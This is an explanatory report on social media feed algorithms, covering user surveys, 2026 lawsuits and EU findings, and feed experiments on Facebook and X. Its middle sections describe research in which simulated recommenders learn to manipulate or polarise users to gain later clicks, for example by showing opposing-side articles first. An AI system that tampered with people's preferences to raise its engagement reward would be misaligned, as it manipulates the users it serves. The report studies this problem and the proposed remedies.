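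The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit of how much ratings ordinarily vary. Posts that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. The political posts it picked were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers did not prefer these political posts to the ones in the chronological feed, even though experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

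The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects whom a person chose to follow. If someone follows angry people, both the chronological feed and the algorithm's feed will contain anger, and only the difference between them is due to the ranking. The researchers also built each participant a third feed from the posts they said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, which would be a drawback of giving people what they ask for.

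The effects are mostly small, and the algorithm's feed made readers feel happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The study measured what people thought of some posts during one survey, so it cannot show whether months of such posts change their political opinions. Researchers have tested that separately in long field experiments.

### How far to trust what people say

A student's daily use of TikTok reveals that she would rather be on it than be the only one off it, which is consistent with wanting it gone. The findings of Bursztyn and colleagues are therefore hard to dismiss by arguing, as economists who rely on revealed preferences might, that people who keep using an app want to use it, whatever they tell a survey.

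The objection from revealed preference is more serious against Allcott and colleagues, but setting a limit is also a choice, and participants gave up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the tool. People therefore reveal two conflicting preferences. For example, a man might limit himself on Monday to an hour of YouTube, then want to keep watching after an hour on Tuesday. Allcott and colleagues favor his Monday preference by definition. A critic could say that people are too strict when they plan, as with New Year's resolutions, and forget how pleasant watching is.

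The follow-up surveys give the critic limited support. People in both treatments said their screen time was closer to their ideal, and that they lost less sleep and procrastinated less. The bonus group also found it easier to concentrate, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. If the hours they gave up had been very enjoyable or very harmful, one would expect these measures to change.

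The study's definition of "addiction" requires neither withdrawal symptoms nor damage to health, so it would cover mild habits such as snacking on crisps. At a trial in 2026, the head of Instagram rejected the word and called extreme use "problematic", according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*. The estimates do not depend on the label, but readers who think of heroin will misjudge them. The average of 48 minutes a day is also a poor guide to the few people whose use is ruining their lives.

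People may also answer carelessly, or say what sounds good, when nothing depends on the answer. This concern applies most to the Twitter study, whose participants may have been embarrassed to admit that they enjoy quarrelling. Bursztyn and colleagues used incentivised experiments, in which answers can have real consequences for the participants. But students who have never known a campus without TikTok had to guess what it would be like, and four weeks without it may not show what giving it up for good would be like. These concerns apply least to the study by Allcott and colleagues, who recorded how people used their phones for 12 weeks.

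### Judgments and settlements in the United States

American plaintiffs have made similar claims in court about "addictive design", meaning features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. Courts have decided few of these cases on their merits. Most of the large sums in the news come from settlements, which do not establish whether the accusations were true.

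The first case to reach a verdict was brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed the platforms' design for her depression and severe distress about her appearance. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram, liable. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

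Jurors saw internal Meta documents, including one that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." This is good evidence that Meta wanted young users, but weaker evidence that anyone set out to make them unable to stop. The jury did, however, find that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The verdict also concerns only one woman, so it does not show how the apps affect a typical user.

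In August a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). Addictive design was one issue in the state, but a jury there had also found Meta liable in March for exposing minors to sexually explicit material and predators.

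Also in August, Meta agreed to settle with nearly all US states. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports a sum of up to $18 billion over ten years and 48 states, while CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* reports $17 billion and 47 states. The agreement needed a court's approval. It would give teenagers a daily limit of two hours that only a parent can switch off, block their feeds at night and mute notifications during school hours. These limits resemble those in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, except that users do not choose them. Because they would apply to all teenagers on Instagram at once, they might also ease the fear of missing out. But the agreement does not cover TikTok or YouTube, so teenagers could spend the time there instead.

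Other cases have ended without a verdict or have yet to be heard. After the K.G.M. trial, the next two test cases brought by teenagers ended in settlements or withdrawal, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit*. In late October, Meta also settled with an 18-year-old from Mississippi, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant in her case. In November, NTV's *YouTube'dan öğrenci bağımlılığı davalarında 3 milyar dolarlık uzlaşma* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion. Most of the districts and a judge would still have to accept the deal. In August, an appeals court allowed more than 3,000 federal lawsuits to go ahead, according to The Straits Times' *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026), but it did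 not uphold their claims.

Plaintiffs have also lost. In November New York's highest court voted 4 to 3 to dismiss claims by survivors and families of victims of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, who argued that addictive platforms had helped to radicalise the gunman. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that, in the claims against Meta, YouTube and several others, the majority did not think the families had adequately argued that the shooting was a foreseeable result of the design. One judge in the majority wrote that users directly harmed by a design might have a claim.

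### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. This law is separate from the AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI. The Commission's findings on addictive design are all preliminary. A company can inspect the Commission's file, reply and offer changes before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

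The Commission issued the first of these findings in February 2026, against TikTok. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll can put users into "autopilot mode", and TikTok's reply that the findings are "categorically false". NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook in July. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that neither Meta nor TikTok had offered anything that would close the cases (Eunews, 2026). Meta disputes the allegations, and the case against it was still open around the start of December, when TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reported on a separate agreement about illegal posts.

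On 6 November, the Commission made a further finding, about TikTok's ranking. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that TikTok's algorithm treats watching a weight-loss video to the end as approval and recommends more, which may worsen anxiety or an eating disorder. The Commission also argues that pressing "not interested" may not help, because watching time counts for more. TikTok says the Commission has misdescribed how its platform works, and by then the Commission had not fined it in any of its cases.

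The Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a signal and to give more weight to what users say they want. Milli and colleagues offer some support for this, since they found that what people engage with differs from what they say they want. But they studied political posts on Twitter and did not test whether a feed harms people with eating disorders. To show that TikTok's feed harms them, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who can search for the same videos but do not get them as recommendations.

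An official told Politico that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that the law provides for. This does not necessarily mean that the rest prefer the present algorithm, because few people change a default setting, and the only alternative to a feed based on their watching time is one with no personalisation at all. The figure does not measure how many would choose a feed based on what they asked for.

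## Whether a recommender gains by changing its users

A feed that treats watch time as approval can serve people badly without changing their tastes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell goes further, arguing that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such algorithms.

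The algorithm gets more clicks from a predictable user because it shows her fewer items she won't click on. A reader with broad tastes might click on items about each of ten topics 30 per cent of the time. If she came to care about only one of those topics and clicked on items about it 80 per cent of the time, the algorithm could fill her feed with that topic and get more than twice as many clicks.

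In 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked for evidence that recommenders were changing their users' preferences. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do so but doubted that existing algorithms did. He reasoned that changing people is hard, so random noise and the gains from showing people what they already like would be much larger than any gain from changing them. He also warned against counting new information as a new preference. If YouTube introduces a woman to a channel and she watches the rest of its videos, she may only have learned that the channel exists.

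A recommender's incentive to change its users, its ability to do so and its actual effect on them each require separate evidence. A recommender has the incentive if it would gain by changing its users, but it has the ability only if its training can find the recommendations that change them. It has an actual effect only if real feeds have changed real people, which can also happen as a by-product, without any incentive. The research below mostly concerns incentive and ability, and most of it relies on invented users.

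### When changing a user pays

Suppose a user clicks on items of type A with probability 0.5 and on items of type B with probability 0.4. Nothing changes her response to A. But once she has seen B three times, she clicks on it with probability 0.8. A recommender shows her ten items, one after another, and can expect these totals:

Only A: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks

Only B: 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 clicks

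A myopic system maximises the chance of a click on the next item. That chance is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so it shows A at every step. A long-horizon system maximises the expected total clicks over all ten steps, so it shows B. It gives up 0.3 expected clicks on the first three items and gains 2.1 on the other seven.

The result depends on how many steps the system optimizes over. A and B both get 2.0 clicks over four steps, and B gets more in total only from the fifth step on. The result also depends on how easily the user changes. If three showings raised her response to B only to 0.45, ten showings of B would get 4.35 clicks, fewer than A would, and the long-horizon system would show A too. Changing her increases total clicks over ten showings only if her response to B rises above about 0.54. Freitas-Groff largely doubts that people change this much.

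His point about noise is weaker for a large platform. If the response to B rose to 0.55, showing B would produce 0.05 more clicks per user, while individual users' totals typically vary by one or two clicks either way. But with about 8,000 users in each of two groups, the expected difference would be twice its standard error, and large platforms have far more users than that. Finding the right sequence is a harder problem, because a real system chooses among millions of items in any order and nobody specifies which sequences to compare.

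As with the cyclist's journeys, the user's clicks do not show whether her beliefs or her preferences have changed.

### Incentives that training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training a system only on the next click does not always remove the incentive to change its users. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a program's incoming data that the program itself has caused. Such a change can be desirable. For example, a collision warning that makes drivers brake changes the data on collisions, as its designers intended.

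A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. If a news site bores its moderate readers until they leave, its average reader becomes more extreme even though nobody's preferences have changed. Researchers who compared the site's audience in two years could easily mistake this for a change in individual preferences.

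Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learning method would tend to produce it given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the program does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and changing the training method can reveal it even when the stated goal stays the same.

In one of their tests, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A program that always cooperates gets 0 points a round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperating is like showing B, since it lowers the score now and raises it later. The researchers trained the program to count only the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates,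 the training has revealed the incentive to score more in later rounds, which it was meant to hide.

With the basic training method, the program almost always learned to defect. It often learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and an outer procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned from the current round alone. But when the procedure compared scores, a copy that had been cooperating was receiving the reward for its earlier cooperation, so the procedure tended to keep it.

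Cooperation also appeared without any outer procedure when the researchers tried Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it was often cooperating when the reward for past cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to the current move.

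A company that keeps whichever version of its ranking model earns the most engagement is also running an outer procedure. Each version may predict only the next click, but this selection favours versions whose early recommendations made users click more later.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Showing a user an article always increased interest in its topic among users of the same type, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in versions that predicted more than about 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which fits the idea that a system must be fairly capable before it can benefit from changing people.

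The researchers wrote the simulation so that its users would change under any recommender. The experiment shows that a different training procedure can increase that change while the goal stays the same. The researchers also tested a remedy that moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it cannot benefit from its own earlier influence. The remedy mostly restored defection in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

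### A recommender that learns to polarise

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender trained to look ahead, which the news simulation did not include. They use "user tampering" to mean influencing users' opinions through recommendations to get more engagement later.

In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. A recommender that records only clicks has identical data on both, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. A diagram of the system's incentives must therefore include the user's hidden interests, because recommendations can change those interests, which affect later clicks.

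Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" when the system has an incentive to influence users' interests. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences. They use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their definition covers more than preferences in the strict sense.

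Their simulation has five invented users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The strong left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The centrist starts at 40 per cent for centrist articles and 20 per cent for each side. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

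A Q-learning program made 30 recommendations to a user at a time. It learned to treat left-wing users in three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter, it showed left-wing and centrist articles and found out which kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

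The program treated right-wing users the opposite way. The centrist, whom the rule did not affect, got centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with four partisan users who were not part of the program's training. This is good evidence that the program was responding to the effect of its recommendations, because nothing else in the simulation makes it worthwhile to show people articles they will probably ignore.

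How much the program gained is less clear. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs settled on tampering even though a policy not designed to tamper did about as well. The result also suggests that planning the manipulation added few clicks, which supports Freitas-Groff. But the comparison is flawed because the alternative also polarises users by accident, since about three of its ten random recommendations would come from the opposing side. A policy with no influence on users might have got far fewer clicks.

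The simulation leaves out most of what makes real recommendation difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy, a guarantee that industrial systems lack. They present the result as showing that tampering can happen, and call for more realistic simulations.

The program in their simulation optimized only for clicks. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) instead simulated a platform designed to change its users' opinions, and built the rewards for that purpose. Sparr did not set out to prove that anyone is doing this now, or that current methods would allow it.

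One possible remedy is to score recommendations by what the user wanted at the start instead of by her clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by influencing her. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. A user who became interested in politics through a friend would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

### Estimating how a recommender will change people

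In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) propose that a company estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before launching it, and penalise the recommender for changes that the company has no reason to trust.

They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, or vector, u. Each item is a vector x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the product

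u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

If the first number stood for politics and the second for sport, a user with preferences (0.8, 0.1) would value a purely political item, (1, 0), at 0.8. In the experiments, each vector is a direction on a circle. An item pointing the same way as the user's preferences is worth 1 to her, one at right angles is worth 0, and one pointing the opposite way is worth −1.

A company cannot observe u, but it has records of the items it offered each user and the ones she chose. The researchers train a model to predict the recorded choices. From a user's history, the model estimates her preferences at the next step and uses them to predict what she will choose from the next list of items. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a list, have the model simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. They then average over many simulations.

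For this to work, the researchers assume that people tend to pick what they value, with some randomness. Without an assumption about how people choose, the same choices could come from many different preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. The model's estimates were still good when the researchers gave it a moderately wrong assumption, but larger errors made them worse.

### Safe shifts and the distance from them

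The researchers list some preference changes that they trust more than others, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them. They do not try to define harmful changes. In one safe shift, the user simply keeps her initial preferences. The other is the "natural preference shift", which would ideally be how her preferences would develop if she could see and consider everything available. As a substitute, the researchers use how her preferences would develop if she saw items at random.

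The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[ x · u − x · v ]

The sum runs over all steps, and E is the average over chance. At each step, x is the item the user picks under the recommender, u is her preferences at that point, and v is what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. D is therefore the part of the items' value to her that depends on the recommender having changed her preferences.

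In the ten-step example, click probabilities can stand in for value, and the user's initial preferences for the safe shift. Ten showings of B earn 6.8 clicks. With her initial preferences, they would have earned 10 × 0.4 = 4.0, so D is 6.8 − 4.0 = 2.8. Showing A never changed her, so its D is 0. Subtracting D reverses the system's choice:

| Item shown ten times | Clicks | Clicks with initial preferences | D | Clicks minus D |
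|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B | 6.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The system switches to A once it subtracts more than about 64 per cent of the penalty D.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the weight. Suppose a random feed would also have given the user some taste for B, so that from the fourth step on she would have clicked on it with probability 0.6. The safe total for B is then 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.4, D falls to 1.4, and B beats A by 5.4 to 5.0. Whether the same recommendations count as acceptable therefore depends on which safe shift is used. That choice depends partly on which preferences deserve protection, and a random feed is not obviously a good model of how preferences develop naturally. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalise some harmless changes.

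The formula also misses some changes that people would mind. Suppose ten showings of A destroyed the user's taste for B but left her taste for A as it was. D would be 0, because it includes only the value of the items she picked. A recommender could narrow someone's interests this way without penalty.

### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because researchers can't directly observe real users' preferences. The simulated users drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in some regions of the circle than in others. This gives a long-horizon system an incentive to move users to the more predictable regions, much as Russell describes.

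The preference model was trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. On histories outside its training data, it estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. The researchers then compared four recommenders. They valued the items users chose in three ways, using the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their natural preferences. The overall score is the sum of the three values, apart from small rounding differences.

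| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the sum of the three values, the ordinary long-horizon recommender did 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 per cent worse than the long-horizon recommender with the penalty. These percentages depend on the researchers' decision to weight the three values equally. In the ten-step example, if a random feed would not have changed the user's tastes, A scores only slightly higher than B on the same sum, with 15.0 against 14.8 (6.8 + 4.0 + 4.0).

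The first column is closest to what a company measures, and the ordinary long-horizon recommender scored highest on it, 31 per cent above the myopic one. But the items its users chose were worth nothing on average when judged by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, users chose items much closer to what they had wanted at the start, but engagement was 30 per cent lower. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though it might matter to a company that depends on advertising.

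The myopic recommender changed people too. With a random feed, most users drifted towards one region of the circle. Both ordinary recommenders pushed them towards a different region, where their choices were more predictable, though the myopic one pushed less strongly. It had no incentive to change anyone's future preferences, but what it showed people still influenced them. In the ten-step example, the myopic system left the user's preferences unchanged only because seeing A had no effect on them. If each showing of A had made her like A a little more, the system would have changed her too.

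The method may be practical for companies, because it needs only records of lists and choices. When the researchers trained the penalised long-horizon recommender entirely on the learned model, it scored 15.52 with the "true" simulated users, close to the 16.05 it scored when trained on them directly. The learned model overestimated the ordinary long-horizon recommender's score, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one.

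Real people may not behave like this. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they expect real preferences to depend on much more than what a feed contains. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, so their 2022 paper, which Russell co-wrote, does not answer Freitas-Groff's question.

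### Displayed ratings and people's own ratings

Laboratory experiments provide evidence that a recommender can change the answers of real people, though in a different way. Many sites display a predicted rating, such as the number of stars the system expects a user to give a film. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three controlled experiments on how such predictions affect the ratings people then give. In two, viewers rated television programmes immediately after watching them.

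The displayed rating worked as an anchor, pulling viewers' own ratings towards it. The effect grew steadily as the researchers moved the displayed number further, and it depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was. Reliability should not matter if viewers were only reacting to a number, so they may partly have treated the prediction as information about the programme's quality. That would make this a change in belief as much as in taste.

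Such an effect can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but gives it three and a half after seeing that the site predicted four. The system's error falls from one star to half a star, although its prediction has not improved. This is auto-induced distributional shift, and it requires no planning by the software. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that the distorted ratings then make later recommendations worse. In randomised experiments reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that displaying ratings graphically biased people less than displaying them as numbers, but no design removed the bias completely.

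A rating given minutes after a programme does not establish a lasting preference. The viewers might have chosen the same programmes the next week whatever number they had seen. The researchers also did not test whether a system could learn to exploit the effect.

### What is known about deployed systems

Some companies train recommenders to increase long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this was a growing trend, though recommenders had traditionally been myopic. They named YouTube and Meta among the leaders in using reinforcement learning for this purpose, and reported significant gains in real-world performance. Some of this work is only loosely connected with what people see in their feeds. Facebook, for instance, experimented with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, 2023), the abstract of a talk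 at Cambridge in March 2023, said that many recommenders had switched to optimising long-term engagement. It posed as an open question whether the resulting incentive leads real systems to manipulate users.

Twitter's ranking in early 2023, by contrast, relied on predicted responses to each post, which is closer to the myopic case. These accounts are all more than three years old, and the companies may have changed their methods since. They do not show which large feeds use long-horizon training in 2026, how many days the horizon covers, or whether any company has checked how such training affects users' tastes.

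Long-horizon training can also benefit users. Rewarding a system for next month's visits can discourage lurid thumbnails that attract clicks today but put people off the site. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest keeping some of this benefit by combining several models. Models representing other interests, such as those of content creators, would account for long-term effects, while the model predicting the user's engagement would not.

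A company could test Russell's claim directly by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon version of its feed for several months, then giving both groups the same feed and comparing what they choose and what they say they want. If the long-horizon group's tastes had become narrower or more extreme, and stayed that way, the long-horizon training would be the likely cause. Outside researchers have run field experiments on real feeds, but these have generally compared a ranked feed with a chronological one rather than two kinds of training.

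## Feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

In autumn 2020, university researchers working with Meta turned off the ranking algorithm for some Facebook and Instagram users for three months and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. In summer 2023, another team did the same on X without the company's help, but also turned the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and those people's opinions moved to the right. Both results may be correct, because an algorithm can lead people to follow new accounts, which they may keep following after it is turned off.

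### Turning the algorithm off in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the Meta experiment, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises how it worked. The researchers placed invitations at the top of American adults' feeds, asking them to answer five surveys and share their activity on the platforms. They randomly assigned the volunteers to either keep the usual algorithmic feed or get a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. They expected the chronological feed to reduce both issue polarisation (how far apart the two sides are on policy) and affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party compared with their own).

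People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, and liked and commented less. They spent some of the time they saved on other apps that also choose content by algorithm. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36 per cent and time on YouTube by 20 per cent.

The content they saw also changed. On Facebook, the share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in either kind of polarisation, in political knowledge or in political participation.

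In another experiment from the same project, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This also had no detectable effect on any of the eight political attitudes they measured.

Facebook's ranking may have had little effect on anyone's politics, or, as Guess and colleagues suggest, three months may have been too short for an effect to appear. They also note that people on the chronological feed had friends still on the algorithmic one, so what those friends passed on may have reflected the algorithm's choices. The effects of the changes may also have cancelled out, if seeing less abuse calmed people and seeing more untrustworthy news agitated them.

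The experiment could not detect any effect that reached both groups. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may change what people write. If politicians post angrier messages because angry messages spread, users with a chronological feed will read them too. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* likewise objects that the Meta studies did not directly test whether ranking by engagement encourages divisive content. The feeds have also changed since then. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram's feed became heavily algorithmic only in the summer of 2021, so the 2020 result is weak evidence about Instagram today.

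### Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta also made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. People on the algorithmic feed were the control group, so the changes altered the experiment's baseline.

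Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook dropped by about 24 per cent around the time of the changes. Suppose a chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts. An algorithmic feed of the same length would have contained 59 during the experiment. If the emergency changes had already cut that number by 24 per cent, the ordinary algorithm would have shown

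59 / 0.76 ≈ 78

and the gap would shrink from 41 per cent to 22. This probably corrects too much, because the drop began on election day, more than a third of the way through the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

The criticism also applies to political attitudes, though it matters less there. If the changes made Facebook's algorithm milder than usual, the researchers compared the chronological feed with that milder version and could have missed an effect of the usual algorithm.

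Guess and colleagues replied in a letter to *Science*, which had published their study. In their paper, they had already acknowledged that a different alternative to the usual algorithm might have given different results. But that caveat doesn't cover the critics' complaint, which is about the feed used for comparison. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not widely discussed them. Meta says it was open about the changes. Wagner has also said that Meta's influence over the agenda limited the researchers' independence, although he considers the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

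### Turning the algorithm on at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used a setting X offered to everyone, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. In 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a "For you" feed, in which an algorithm reordered those posts, left some out and added posts from other accounts. The "For you" feed was the default, and 76 per cent of the participants were using it when the experiment began.

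The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the chronological or algorithmic feed, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This let the researchers test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to the algorithmic one, and 1,841 of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed were assigned to the chronological one.

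Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on had these effects:

- They gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7).
- They were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2).
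- They were less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0).

The intervals are wide, and the first two effects could be smaller than one point. Testing many questions also makes it more likely that some will show an effect by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Affective polarisation and support for a party did not change. Most of the shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

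Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. The researchers report attrition of about 21.8 per cent, presumably because they also count people who were assigned a feed but never finished the first survey. The rate was almost the same for both feeds. The researchers also calculated how much the results could change if the two groups had lost different kinds of people, and concluded that attrition did not explain the results.

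About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A browser extension that some of them installed recorded 89 per cent compliance. The estimates above include the people who did not comply, so they may slightly understate the effect of using the algorithm.

### Why switching it off changed so little

The averages for all four groups at the end of the experiment, in per cent, show the asymmetry:

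| Starting feed | Assigned feed | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

The group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout answered differently from the other three, which had all used the algorithm before or during the experiment and gave similar answers. Meta's experiment compared only the equivalent of the bottom two rows, and Gauthier and colleagues would also have found no difference if they had made only that comparison.

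The lack of an effect in the bottom two rows is probably real. Switching the algorithm off moved opinions on the combined index by 0.02 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction. The reported P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27.3 per cent of posts against 21.5) and far fewer by news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7). Political posts were also somewhat more likely to be conservative. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, by 3.7 percentage points (0.5 to 7.0), and the increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. People who switched it off did not significantly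 change the kinds of accounts they followed.

A hypothetical user shows how this could hide an effect. He follows 40 accounts that each post once a day, none of them activists. The algorithm then introduces him to two activists who each post five times a day, and he follows both. If he returns to the chronological feed, 10 of its 50 daily posts, or 20 per cent, will come from activists. If activists' share of his algorithmic feed was 25 per cent, an experiment that switches the algorithm on would raise their share from 0 to 25 per cent, while one that switches it off would lower it only from 25 to 20 per cent.

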